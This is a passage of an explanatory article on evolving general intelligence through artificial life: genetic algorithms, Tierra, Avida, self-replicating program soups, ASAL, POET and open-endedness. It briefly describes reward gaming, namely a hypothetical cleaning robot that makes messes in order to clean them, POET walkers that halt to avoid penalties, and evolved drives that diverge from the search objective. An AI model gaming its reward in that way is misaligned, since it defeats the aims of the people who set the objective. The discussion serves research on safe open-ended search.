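# Evolving artificial general intelligence: artificial life, evolved agents and the prospect of taming them

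## What it means to evolve an intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence across all domains, rather than in just one, such as chess. No definition is universally accepted. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) defined it only as "as smart or smarter than humans" because he considered the debate over definitions old and unresolved.

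Evolution has produced intelligence of that order at least once, in people, without a designer. Organisms copied themselves with small errors, some copies left more descendants than others, and over several billion years this process produced human brains. Clune treats that history as an existence proof that a simple, unintelligent process can generate a general intelligence, given the right conditions and a vast amount of computation. Some researchers hope to run a comparable process in software. Much of their work belongs to artificial life, the field that builds and studies lifelike processes in software, machines or chemistry.

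### The conditions for evolution

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a gene or a computer program that writes its own code into another stretch of memory. Biologists distinguish replicators from the things that have to survive in the world, which the philosopher David Hull called interactors (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). For example, a wolf is an interactor and its genes are replicators. In software, the interactor is usually an agent, a program that acts in some environment. Its genome is the inherited description (code, network weights or other parameters) that specifies how to build it. An agent's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, or the score that decides this number.

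The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
- **Differences in reproduction:** those differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce.
- **Heredity:** the fitness of offspring correlates with that of their parents.

The population changes while all three conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith (2007) thinks this may be the most cited summary of the theory, though he offers two reformulations in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*.

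The conditions do not require DNA, life or competition for scarce food. If two strains of bacteria that inherit different division rates grow in more broth than they can use, the faster one still comes to make up nearly all of the population. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues evolved bare RNA molecules in a test tube, using an enzyme to copy them. In the presence of a chemical that hindered copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one original molecule becomes about a thousand in 41 minutes, while one mutant becomes about one and a half million. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so fitness depends on the environment.

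In natural selection, some individuals survive and reproduce more than others without anyone choosing them. In artificial selection, or breeding, a person or a program chooses which individuals reproduce. In *Digital husbandry* (1995), the biologist Thomas Ray gives the example of cabbage, kale, broccoli, cauliflower and Brussels sprouts, which breeders derived from a single plant species.

### A small evolutionary algorithm, worked by hand

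An evolutionary algorithm is a search that repeatedly varies candidates, tests them and copies the more successful ones. The best-known family, genetic algorithms, goes back to John Holland's work in the 1960s. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, lists the usual parts: a population of genomes, most often strings of 0s and 1s; a fitness function that scores each one; selection of parents according to score; crossover, which swaps segments between two parents; and mutation, which occasionally flips a bit.

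A simple program might evolve genomes of eight bits, with fitness defined as the number of ones. The best possible genome is 11111111, but the program has no rule for writing ones, only the scores. It starts with four random strings. In each generation, it deletes the two lowest scorers and duplicates the other two, which is one of several selection rules that Mitchell and Forrest (1993) mention in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. It then pairs the duplicates, crosses each pair at a random point, and flips one random bit in the population.

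| Generation | Genomes, with the number of ones in each | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 01100010 (3), 11010010 (4), 00010100 (2), 10101101 (5) | 3.5 |
| 1 | 11011101 (6), 10100011 (4), 11101101 (6), 10010010 (3) | 4.75 |
| 2 | 11001101 (5), 11111101 (7), 11011101 (6), 01101101 (5) | 5.75 |

The parents in generation 0 are 11010010 and 10101101. Cutting both in the middle and joining the first half of the first (1101) to the second half of the second (also 1101) gives 11011101, which has six ones, more than either parent. The leftover halves make 10100010, which has three, and a chance mutation in the last bit raises that to four. The other pair, cut after the second bit, yields one string with six ones and one with three. Crossover alone never changes a pair's total number of ones, which is nine in both cases, but it can distribute them unevenly, and selection then keeps the strings with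 more.

The two strings that scored six become the next parents. One pair, cut after the third bit, produces offspring that score seven and five. The other pair, cut after the sixth bit, has identical bits after the cut, so its offspring are copies of the parents. A mutation then lowers the score of one copy.

By generation 2, every string has a 0 in the seventh place. Two strings in generation 1 had a 1 there, but selection removed them because they scored badly for other reasons. Crossover can't restore this useful bit, so it can return only through mutation.

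That wait is easy to calculate for the simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) algorithm. It repeatedly copies a string of *n* bits, flipping each bit with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the string with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) shows that when *s* bits are wrong, the chance of flipping one wrong bit and nothing else is at least *s*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most *en*/*s* copies. Adding these bounds from *s* = *n* down to *s* = 1 gives *en*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which grows roughly as *n* log *n*. For 100 bits, the average total is at most about 1,400 copies, in a space of about 10³⁰ possible strings.

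This speed depends on a score that gives credit for every small step. If fitness counts only the unbroken run of ones from the left, the same algorithm takes time that grows as *n*² to reach the same string, according to *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017). Without any partial credit, the search can fail outright. Mitchell and Forrest describe a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which a network had 20 connections and only one of about a million settings earned any reward. Evolution alone never found that setting. The population did find it when genomes could leave some connections open and each individual got 1,000 random guesses at them during its lifetime, because this learning let near misses earn partial credit.

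In all of these cases the programmer wrote the fitness function, so the selection was artificial. A computer can also host natural selection. Mitchell and Forrest give the example of a simulated world by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which agents moved about a grid, ate, hid from predators, and reproduced once they had stored enough energy. There was no fitness function, so fitness emerged from what happened to each agent. Every agent inherited two small neural networks (simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights). One rated how good the agent's situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learning adjusted its weights whenever the ratings rose or fell. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before extinction, followed closely by those that only learned. Populations that only evolved did much worse.

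### Gradient descent on human data

Developers train today's leading AI models by a different method. A language model is a very large neural network, and in the main phase of its training it predicts the next piece of a text, mostly text that people wrote. A program measures the error *L*, works out how steeply *L* rises or falls with each weight *w*, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

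*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number *η* sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. Later training on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers also adjusts the weights by following a gradient.

A simple evolutionary algorithm gets a single number from each test, so it has to try changes without knowing which will help. Gradient descent gets a direction for every weight from one calculation, which saves a lot of computation when there are billions of weights, but it needs a quantity with a usable slope. Evolution works on anything a program can vary and score, including program code, body plans and the rules by which an agent learns.

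The data matter at least as much as the algorithm. Human writing records the results of human thought, so a model trained on it picks up human concepts and many human habits. An agent that evolves from scratch in a simulated world has no human writing to learn from, so its knowledge and goals come from whatever helped its ancestors reproduce.

Evolution and gradient-based methods can also be combined. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) mainly distinguishes directed search, in which the experimenter writes down the desired outcome and optimizes for it, from open-ended search, in which the experimenter sets up conditions and waits to see what emerges. Either kind of search can use evolution or gradients.

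### Why the search stops, and what "open-ended" adds

The eight-bit population is finished once it reaches 11111111, because there is no better solution to find. On harder problems, evolutionary algorithms often stop improving before they find the best solution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros observed in *Open-endedness* (2017) that most of them run for perhaps a couple of days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck.

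Part of the trouble is that selecting for performance discards features that might only become useful later. An algorithm that rewards running speed, for example, will discard a structure that might one day become a wing if it doesn't make the candidate faster now. Stanley and Lehman's novelty search instead rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In a simulation of two-legged robots that could not walk at first, this produced better walkers on average than breeding from the best walkers did. But novelty also runs out, because a maze has a limited number of places to go and there are only so many sensible ways to walk.

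Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms instead of settling on one solution, as evolution on Earth has done for billions of years. Stanley and colleagues argue that open-ended evolution, at its fullest, must generate new problems as well as new solutions. In their example, trees evolved as one way of surviving, and their existence then made it possible for giraffes to survive by eating leaves high off the ground.

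Researchers still have only hypotheses about what a program needs for open-ended evolution. Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions in 2014. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they reproduce; new individuals must create new ways of passing it; individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world; and their potential size and complexity must have no upper limit. Stanley later thought the third might be unnecessary. The all-ones problem fails the second and fourth conditions, since no string alters what another string has to do and its genomes can never exceed eight bits. Richer systems also fell short. In 2017 Stanley and colleagues judged that no algorithm had yet shown even a hint of nature's inventiveness, and they acknowledged that measuring open-endedness was an unsolved problem.

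### Three levels of aims

The result of such a process can differ from what the experimenter wants in two ways, so Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, including safety. The search incentive (their term is "explicit incentive") is what the search rewards, which may differ from the ideal objective. The agent's drives ("agent incentives") are what an evolved agent pursues, which may differ from what the search rewards.

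Their example is the human species. Suppose somebody had started life on Earth to obtain a beneficial general intelligence. That would be the ideal objective. The search incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence or benefit. Human drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, are different again, though each tended to help our ancestors leave children. These drives never matched the search incentive exactly, and the match got worse when the environment changed. People now use birth control, and in rich countries, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

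The behaviour that evolution rewards can differ from what the experimenter wants, even when the experimenter tries to reward the desired result directly. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose fitness rises with each mess it cleans up, so evolution may favour robots that make messes first. In open-ended search, the reward is less closely tied to the desired result from the start. An experimenter who rewards survival in the hope of getting intelligence is betting that survival will require it.

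Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard every such gap as a defect. Much of what people value, including love, justice and art, exists because humans do not pursue reproduction single-mindedly. This is a fair point about humans, but the drives of other evolved agents might depart from the search incentive in ways people would find worthless or dangerous.

### The proposal in three steps

The proposal to evolve a safe general intelligence is to build a world in which evolution keeps going, let minds arise in it, and then breed those minds to be safe. Ray worked on the first step. He built Tierra, a system in which self-copying programs evolve inside a computer, and *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes his plan to extend it across the internet. Clune made the second step a research programme called AI-generating algorithms, which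 are algorithms that learn by themselves how to produce general AI. For the third step, Ray wanted people to domesticate the wild programs, much as their ancestors had domesticated dogs and corn. Domestication here means changing a population by selective breeding so that it lives safely and usefully with people.

Ray put breeding last because breeders can only work with variations on forms that already exist. His main purpose was to produce useful software that companies could sell, and reducing "unruly wild behavior" was part of making it usable. Ecoffet and colleagues focus on safety. They include further breeding by hand among the kinds of human input that might make open-ended search safer, and cite dogs and tame foxes as evidence that evolved creatures can respond strongly to later shaping. They raise the idea as a research question and say they have few confident recommendations.

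## Worlds in which programs evolve by surviving and copying themselves

In a standard evolutionary algorithm, the computer scores each genome and makes the copies. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection, because freely evolving programs will find ways of exploiting one another that no programmer would think to reward. He therefore built a world in which programs had to copy themselves and received no score.

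### Tierra

Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") is a simulated computer whose memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block of memory and its own simulated processor. It can read and run code anywhere in the soup, but it can write only to its own block and to one other, which it reserves for an offspring.

Ray designed a new machine language for this world because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program. The language has only 32 instructions, and programs refer to locations in memory by pattern instead of by numerical address. For example, a jump instruction followed by the pattern 0001 leads to the nearest 1110.

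Each run starts with a single program, 80 instructions long, that Ray wrote by hand. It reproduces in four steps:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own.

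It then repeats from the second step until it dies. The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later copy takes 813.

A routine called the slicer gives the programs short turns on the real processor. Another routine, the reaper, starts removing programs once they fill about 80% of the soup. This happens after about 400,000 instructions, when about 375 programs are alive. The reaper removes the program at the front of a queue. Newborn programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward, so old and faulty programs tend to die first.

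Tierra is also designed to introduce errors. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and about one bit somewhere in the soup for every 10,000 instructions they execute. Occasionally an instruction does something slightly wrong, such as adding two instead of one.

With these errors and the competition for memory and processor time, Tierra meets Lewontin's conditions without a fitness function. Selection favors programs that copy themselves quickly and stay away from the front of the reaper's queue.

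### What evolved in Tierra, and why it levelled off

Within 100 million instructions, about a dozen sizes of program typically coexisted in the soup. One run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 sizes, of which 367 reached a population of five or more. Many of the changes were adaptations to other programs. Parasites, for example, ran a neighbour's copying code instead of carrying their own. Some changes were neat solutions to problems in copying. In one run, programs evolved that had no pattern to mark their end and instead calculated their length by doubling the distance from their beginning to a pattern in the middle.

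Even so, the programs never became much more than copiers. In 1995 Ray blamed the simplicity of their world. He wrote that a much more complex program could not outcompete an efficient copier of twenty to sixty bytes, because it would take far longer to replicate.

This penalty is heavy. The first program, which has 80 instructions, executes about ten instructions for each one it copies, so a program of 400 instructions working at the same pace would need to execute about 4,000 to reproduce. If both get equal processor time, the shorter program reproduces five times while the longer one reproduces once. If none die, there are then 32 short programs and two long ones.

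But the penalty for length can't be the whole explanation. In his longest runs, Ray removed the penalty by setting the slicer to give programs processor time in proportion to their length. The programs in these populations stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, they jumped to between about 400 and 800 instructions long, then levelled off again.

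Copying errors also limit program length. At Ray's settings, a program of 80 instructions has an error in roughly 3% to 8% of its copies, while a program of 1,000 instructions averages between 0.4 and one error per copy. Two communities whose programs reached lengths of 700 to 1,400 instructions died out shortly afterwards, and Ray suspected that their genomes had become too long to copy reliably.

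In one Tierra run where the slicer favoured large programs, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions. But longer genomes are not necessarily more capable. As Ray put it, "There is just no need to do anything more complicated than copy yourself quickly," since Tierra rewarded only abilities that helped a program reproduce.

### Network Tierra

Ray's remedy was to make the environment more demanding. He planned to run Tierra in the background on thousands of volunteers' computers and let programs send messages and their own genomes between machines. Each machine would give Tierra only the processor time its owner wasn't using, so there would usually be more of it at night. A program that only copied itself in one place would lose processor time when the owner came back in the morning, so programs that could detect spare capacity elsewhere and move there would do better.

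Ray imagined populations that migrated around the planet every day to stay on the dark side, and programs made of many cells, some of which would act as distant sense organs. Crowding would add complications, since the programs could not all fit on the best machine. He hoped that complexity would then lead to more complexity. His model was the rainforest that grows on white sand, where the physical surroundings are only sand, air, water and sunlight but support hundreds of thousands of species, whose adaptations are mostly to one another.

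Network Tierra became working software, but the documents cited here give no evidence that it overcame the plateau or produced the hoped-for explosion of complexity. In July 1996, Ray was still preparing the network (*Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, 1996). *Digital Biodiversity Reserve*, a page from April 1997, still describes greater complexity as something "hoped" for. Ray's undated *Network Tierra FAQ* calls the system operational but not ready for distribution. *Tierra.doc* (1998), the manual for version 5.0, credits two programmers with code for the network version.

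### Avida

Another way to encourage complexity is to reward it directly. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. Its programs copy themselves, as in Tierra, but they also get extra processor time for completing computational tasks such as adding two numbers, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. In the magazine article *Digital Evolution*, Adami said that Tierra had proved computer programs could evolve, and that he wanted a system for controlled experiments like those the biologist Richard Lenski ran on bacteria.

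With this extra time, the smallest programs no longer always reproduce fastest. For example, if a program doubles in length by acquiring code for a task that earns it four times as much processor time, it reproduces about twice as fast as before.

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* gives Avida's default settings. The world is a grid of 60 by 60 cells, each holding one program at most, so the population cannot exceed 3,600. The first program has 100 instructions. About 15 of them do the copying, and the other 85 do nothing but provide raw material for mutation. Each genome mutates 0.85 times per generation on average. Each offspring goes into one of the eight cells around its parent, replacing any program already there.

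In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to investigate whether mutation and selection can produce a complex feature. Their main test was a logic function called EQU (short for "equals"), which compares two strings of bits and returns a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* explains that a program can build EQU from simpler logic functions, and that the experiment examined what happens when those functions also earn rewards.

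Populations often evolved complex functions, which required many instructions to run in a coordinated way, by building on simpler functions that had evolved earlier, provided that selection favoured the simpler functions too. No particular intermediate function was essential, so populations could reach the same result by several routes. The first programs to perform a complex function differed by only one or two mutations from parents that couldn't, because earlier selection had already assembled most of what the function needed.

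Avida provides good evidence that evolution can reach a complicated result when the intermediate steps are rewarded. It is weaker evidence for open-ended evolution, because the experimenters write the list of rewarded tasks. Once a population performs the hardest task on the list, further rewards can come only from doing the same tasks faster.

*Evolution of biological complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) defines the complexity of a genome as the amount of information it stores about its environment. This definition suggests a general reason why complexity levels off, which is that a simple, unchanging world has only a limited amount of information for a genome to store.

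### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with a soup of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Each string was a program in BFF, which extends a very small programming language and treats only ten of the 256 possible byte values as commands. The commands move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop.

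In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the strings at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited number of steps and cuts it back in half. The commands act on the joined string itself, so either half can overwrite itself or the other. The system has no fitness function and no built-in way for programs to reproduce.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first lasting family of copiers began with events around epoch 2,355. A short random start was rarely enough by itself, as only three of 1,000 soups were taken over within 128 epochs. When the researchers switched off random mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, copiers still took over in about half the runs. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves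 and one another.

Whether replicators emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the researchers never saw a replicator emerge. The shortest one they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Hand-written replicators spread readily in both versions, so the difficulty was in producing the first one.

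Two members of the original team have since helped revise the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test for self-copying, which let them detect the first replicator before it took over. They then compared the soup with drawing strings at random.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Pairs of strings run together in the BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
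| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, with the byte frequencies that BFF writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, half of whose bytes are commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra value that helps line up the copy | 94,000 |

Running the programs together was therefore about six times better than random sampling, but much worse than sampling with well-chosen frequencies. The comparison is slightly biased against the soup, since the researchers knew what a copier needs when they chose the last two distributions. When they changed only one byte in a hundred at each step, with all values equally likely, the average rose to 440 million. Still, Knierim and colleagues argue convincingly that program interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search. Interaction becomes indispensable afterwards, when it lets a replicator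 spread.

The first replicator in BFF is also less improbable than it sounds. One in 29 million is roughly the chance of getting three particular bytes right (one in 17 million). If a replicator needed 25 exact bytes, the chance would be about one in 10⁶⁰, although in practice many variants would probably work. John Koza had earlier found some replicators by random search among Lisp programs, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

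### Rewarding the new replicators for useful work

A soup full of copiers raises Ray's problem again, because the programs only need to copy themselves. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, addressed it by combining a random start with rewards for computation. They filled 32 grids, or niches, with a total of 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Each niche had its own polynomial for programs to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three sampled inputs interacted with another program every time, or slightly less often if its calculation took many steps. A program that failed interacted only 30% of the time. Passing the test only gave a program more chances to copy itself, so it still had to evolve a way to copy.

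The first replicators to spread copied themselves with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. The number of solved tasks fell as they took over, because they had no room for anything else. They were later displaced by a more compact replicator that used an instruction for copying a whole block of memory. It took up only a few bytes and left the rest free for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks recovered and grew. The compact replicator also took over when there were no tasks, because it tolerated mutations better, but rewards for arithmetic sped up the change considerably.

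This qualifies Ray's diagnosis. Programs that copied themselves efficiently did outcompete those that copied inefficiently, as he would have predicted, but evolution continued because the world rewarded programs for what they did with the space they saved.

Dividing the population into niches also mattered. When 5% of pairings could cross between niches, code from easier problems helped seed solutions to harder ones. When the whole population worked on one problem at a time, it solved at most 15 of the simplest problems, even though each had 32 times as many programs working on it. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

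In a control experiment where the system copied the programs, the population solved more of the hard arithmetic tasks, because the programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation. This is a reason to build in the copying if the only goal is capable programs. However, evolving replication from scratch led to a wider variety of ways to solve each task.

### Measuring whether anything new is still appearing

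The simplest measure is a count of genotypes, but mutation always produces new variants, most of which make no difference. Ray's system saved every genotype that reproduced accurately, and it produced over 29,000 genotypes in several days of running.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's statistics of evolutionary activity are meant to distinguish adaptation from persistence by chance. A computer keeps a counter for each component, such as a gene or genotype, and raises it for as long as the component persists in the population. It does the same for a "neutral shadow", a parallel population with matching births and deaths but no selection. Components that persist longer than expected from the shadow are probably useful. If such components keep arriving, evolution is still producing new adaptations. The result depends on what the researcher chooses to count as a component.

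Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a measure of structure that they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = *H* − *K*/*n*

Here *H* is the average information per byte, based only on how often each value occurs, *K* is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, and *n* is the number of bytes. No program can calculate *K* in general, so the researchers used the soup's compressed size instead. In random noise, *H* and *K*/*n* are both eight bits, so the score is zero. If the soup consists of many copies of one string of 64 different bytes, *H* is six bits and *K*/*n* is almost zero, so the score is close to six. A jump in the score is therefore a good sign that replicators have taken over, but a high score doesn't show that anything new is still evolving, because a soup frozen in that state would keep the same score forever.

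Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, measure novelty through a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on broad data. Their method, called ASAL, mainly uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers so that similar things get similar lists. ASAL films a simulated world, compares each frame with all the earlier ones, and records the similarity to the closest match:

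score = average over *t* of [ max over *t′* < *t* of similarity(frame *t*, frame *t′*) ]

A low score means that the world keeps looking unlike its own past. A world that freezes or repeats itself gets a high one.

The researchers applied this to all 262,144 worlds in a family of cellular automata, in which cells on a grid turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Conway's Game of Life, famous for its intricate patterns, ranked among the 5% most open-ended. ASAL can also search for worlds that match a written description. A search for "one cell" followed by "two cells" found rules under which a cell-like pattern divides.

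*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends ASAL to ASAL++ by adding a second model, Gemma 3. Gemma 3 proposes new targets, ASAL searches for simulations that meet them, and the process repeats. The experiments used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life whose patterns often resemble microscopic organisms.

In both systems, the search changes a world's rules or starting state from outside, and the model evaluates only the pictures. This helps with the old problem of telling interesting novelty from noise, because these models' representations of images resemble human ones to some degree. But a world can look new without containing anything that behaves more intelligently. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who argue that no measure can capture open-endedness.

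### The distance from general intelligence

None of these worlds has produced anything close to general intelligence. Tierra's programs copied themselves and exploited their neighbours. Avida's programs evolved to compute logic functions that a programmer could write in a few minutes. The programs of Cicala and colleagues evaluated polynomials for 16 possible inputs and kept only the last eight bits of the answer. In an extended version with 64 niches, they reached sixth-degree polynomials. None of the papers on these experiments reports a program that can learn an unfamiliar skill, plan ahead or use language.

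More computing power would not necessarily close the gap, because several limits are part of the design. A genome of 32 bytes can hold only a short routine, and programs can exhaust a fixed list of tasks. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge the limit on length, the narrow range of tasks and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate on a solution. Kumar and colleagues hope that better foundation models, enough computing power and the right kind of simulated world could eventually take a search from simple cells to "an artificial alien civilization". But their preliminary tests suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

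## Algorithms that breed both the learner and its tasks

In Tierra, Avida and most similar worlds, people design the environment and only the programs in it evolve. Clune thinks this is why none of them has produced anything like the explosion of complexity on Earth. He wants an algorithm to generate the environments too, along with as much else as possible.

### Clune's case for learning everything

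In 2019, most AI researchers were following what Clune calls the manual path. They looked for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assumed that somebody would later combine them. Clune lists dozens of candidates, from types of network layer to planning algorithms. He doubts that anyone could easily fit them all together by hand, since a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest.

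He also argues that learned parts tend to replace hand-designed ones once there is enough data and computing power. His clearest example is computer vision. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand, but these didn't work well. They then designed detectors for features such as edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features as well and performed better. By 2019, the best result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, came from a network whose layout an algorithm had found.

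Clune expects this trend to continue until an algorithm learns three things that researchers usually design:

- the architecture, meaning how the parts of a neural network connect;
- the learning algorithm, which a slow outer search would improve until agents learn new tasks quickly within their own lifetimes, much as evolution produced brains that learn;
- the training environments, including their order and what counts as success in each.

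He considers the environments the hardest of these because nobody knows how to score them. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman that breeding bacteria for their IQ test scores would lead nowhere, since the test gives no useful signal until the test-taker is about as intelligent as a child. He tentatively suggests keeping an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. The history of computer vision offers limited support on this point, because vision researchers had labelled images and an agreed score, and a curriculum for general intelligence has neither.

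Clune insists that AI-generating algorithms are not an "evolutionary approach", because the outer search doesn't have to be an evolutionary algorithm. It could instead follow gradients or use Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next one. He also had a tactical reason. Many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods, and he didn't want them to write off his idea by association. The success of an AI-generating algorithm therefore wouldn't necessarily be a success for evolutionary methods, even though evolution on Earth is Clune's main evidence that the approach can work.

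He thought, with high uncertainty, that this approach was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first. He expected it to need extraordinary amounts of computing power, and he warned that worlds built on violent competition might produce violent minds.

### POET

Clune had already helped build an algorithm that generates its own environments. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it on simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a neural network with about 2,800 adjustable numbers. The environments are obstacle courses. Each course has a genome that sets the heights of its stumps and steps, the widths of its gaps, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground.

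A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

Each run starts with one pair, a flat course and a walker with random weights, and then repeats three operations:

1. **Mutating courses.** Once its walker scores 200, a course can have offspring. POET copies the course and changes some of its numbers, for example by making the tallest stumps 0.2 units taller. It then tests the new course and discards it if the walker it inherits scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, the most novel courses have priority. At most 20 courses stay active, and new ones push out the oldest.
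2. **Training walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course.
3. **Transferring walkers.** POET regularly tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

For the training, Wang and colleagues used an evolution strategy. It tries *n* = 512 random variations of a walker's weights *w* and then updates them:

*w* ← *w* + (*α*/*nσ*) · sum over *i* of *E*(*w* + *σε*ᵢ) *ε*ᵢ

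Each *ε*ᵢ is a list of random numbers, *σ* sets the size of the variations, *E* is the score and *α* is the step size. The weights move towards variations that score well. In effect, this uses many single scores to estimate the slope that gradient descent calculates directly. Other algorithms that learn from rewards could replace this one.

POET produced courses that the evolution strategy could not solve from scratch. On three such courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoided the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried training a new walker on a series of gradually harder courses leading up to each target. This often worked for the easier targets but failed on the harder ones.

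These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the target courses from those it had already solved. POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course chosen in advance. The gradual training was also limited to the amount of training POET did along the target's own line of ancestors, which leaves out POET's training on its other branches.

A cleaner test ran POET with transfers switched off. It solved no courses in the hardest category, although all three normal runs had solved courses in that category. Each normal run made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker, and about half succeeded.

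Transfer helped in one case where a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then created a variant of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The crouching walker scored only 309 with the same amount of training, and it still did not stand after 3,000 more iterations on flat ground.

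POET can vary only the numbers in its courses' genomes, so, as Clune pointed out, it could never produce a door, a swimming world or a game of chess. The follow-up *Enhanced POET* (2020) also acknowledged that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

### Larger worlds, and worlds that a model generates

Later systems enlarged the space of tasks. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AdA, an agent that learned in a three-dimensional world called XLand2, a successor to XLand. XLand2 has 25 billion possible tasks, which combine different landscapes with different games. The training system prioritized the tasks from which AdA could learn most. AdA gradually learned to handle tasks it had never met in training, some at the first attempt and others after a few tries.

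But new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, a problem POET also had at a much smaller scale. Hughes and colleagues blame the limits of the task space and of the agent's network, because bigger agents and larger sets of tasks both helped AdA to generalize.

One way to remove that limit is to write each environment as program code, which can describe far more than a short list of numbers. OMNI-EPIC, which Clune developed with Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and Antoine Cully, does this. It uses a foundation model to estimate which tasks people would find interesting. This helps it avoid generating endless tasks that are new but pointless.

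Another way is to learn the simulator. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given an action or a description. Hughes and colleagues cite Genie, a world model from 2024, and suggest combining such models with learned reward models to produce an endless curriculum of realistic tasks. This might also answer Clune's open question of how to keep generated worlds relevant to ours.

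Evolving agents and their tasks together was still largely a plan in 2024, and researchers have not fully combined the two since. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2, a 2025 agent for virtual worlds, in support of tasks that change along with the agent, but its own evolving agents train on fixed sets of tasks.

### A definition of open-endedness

AdA's levelling off raises the question of how to tell whether a system is still producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues answer it from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things (they call them artifacts) and tries to predict the later ones. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

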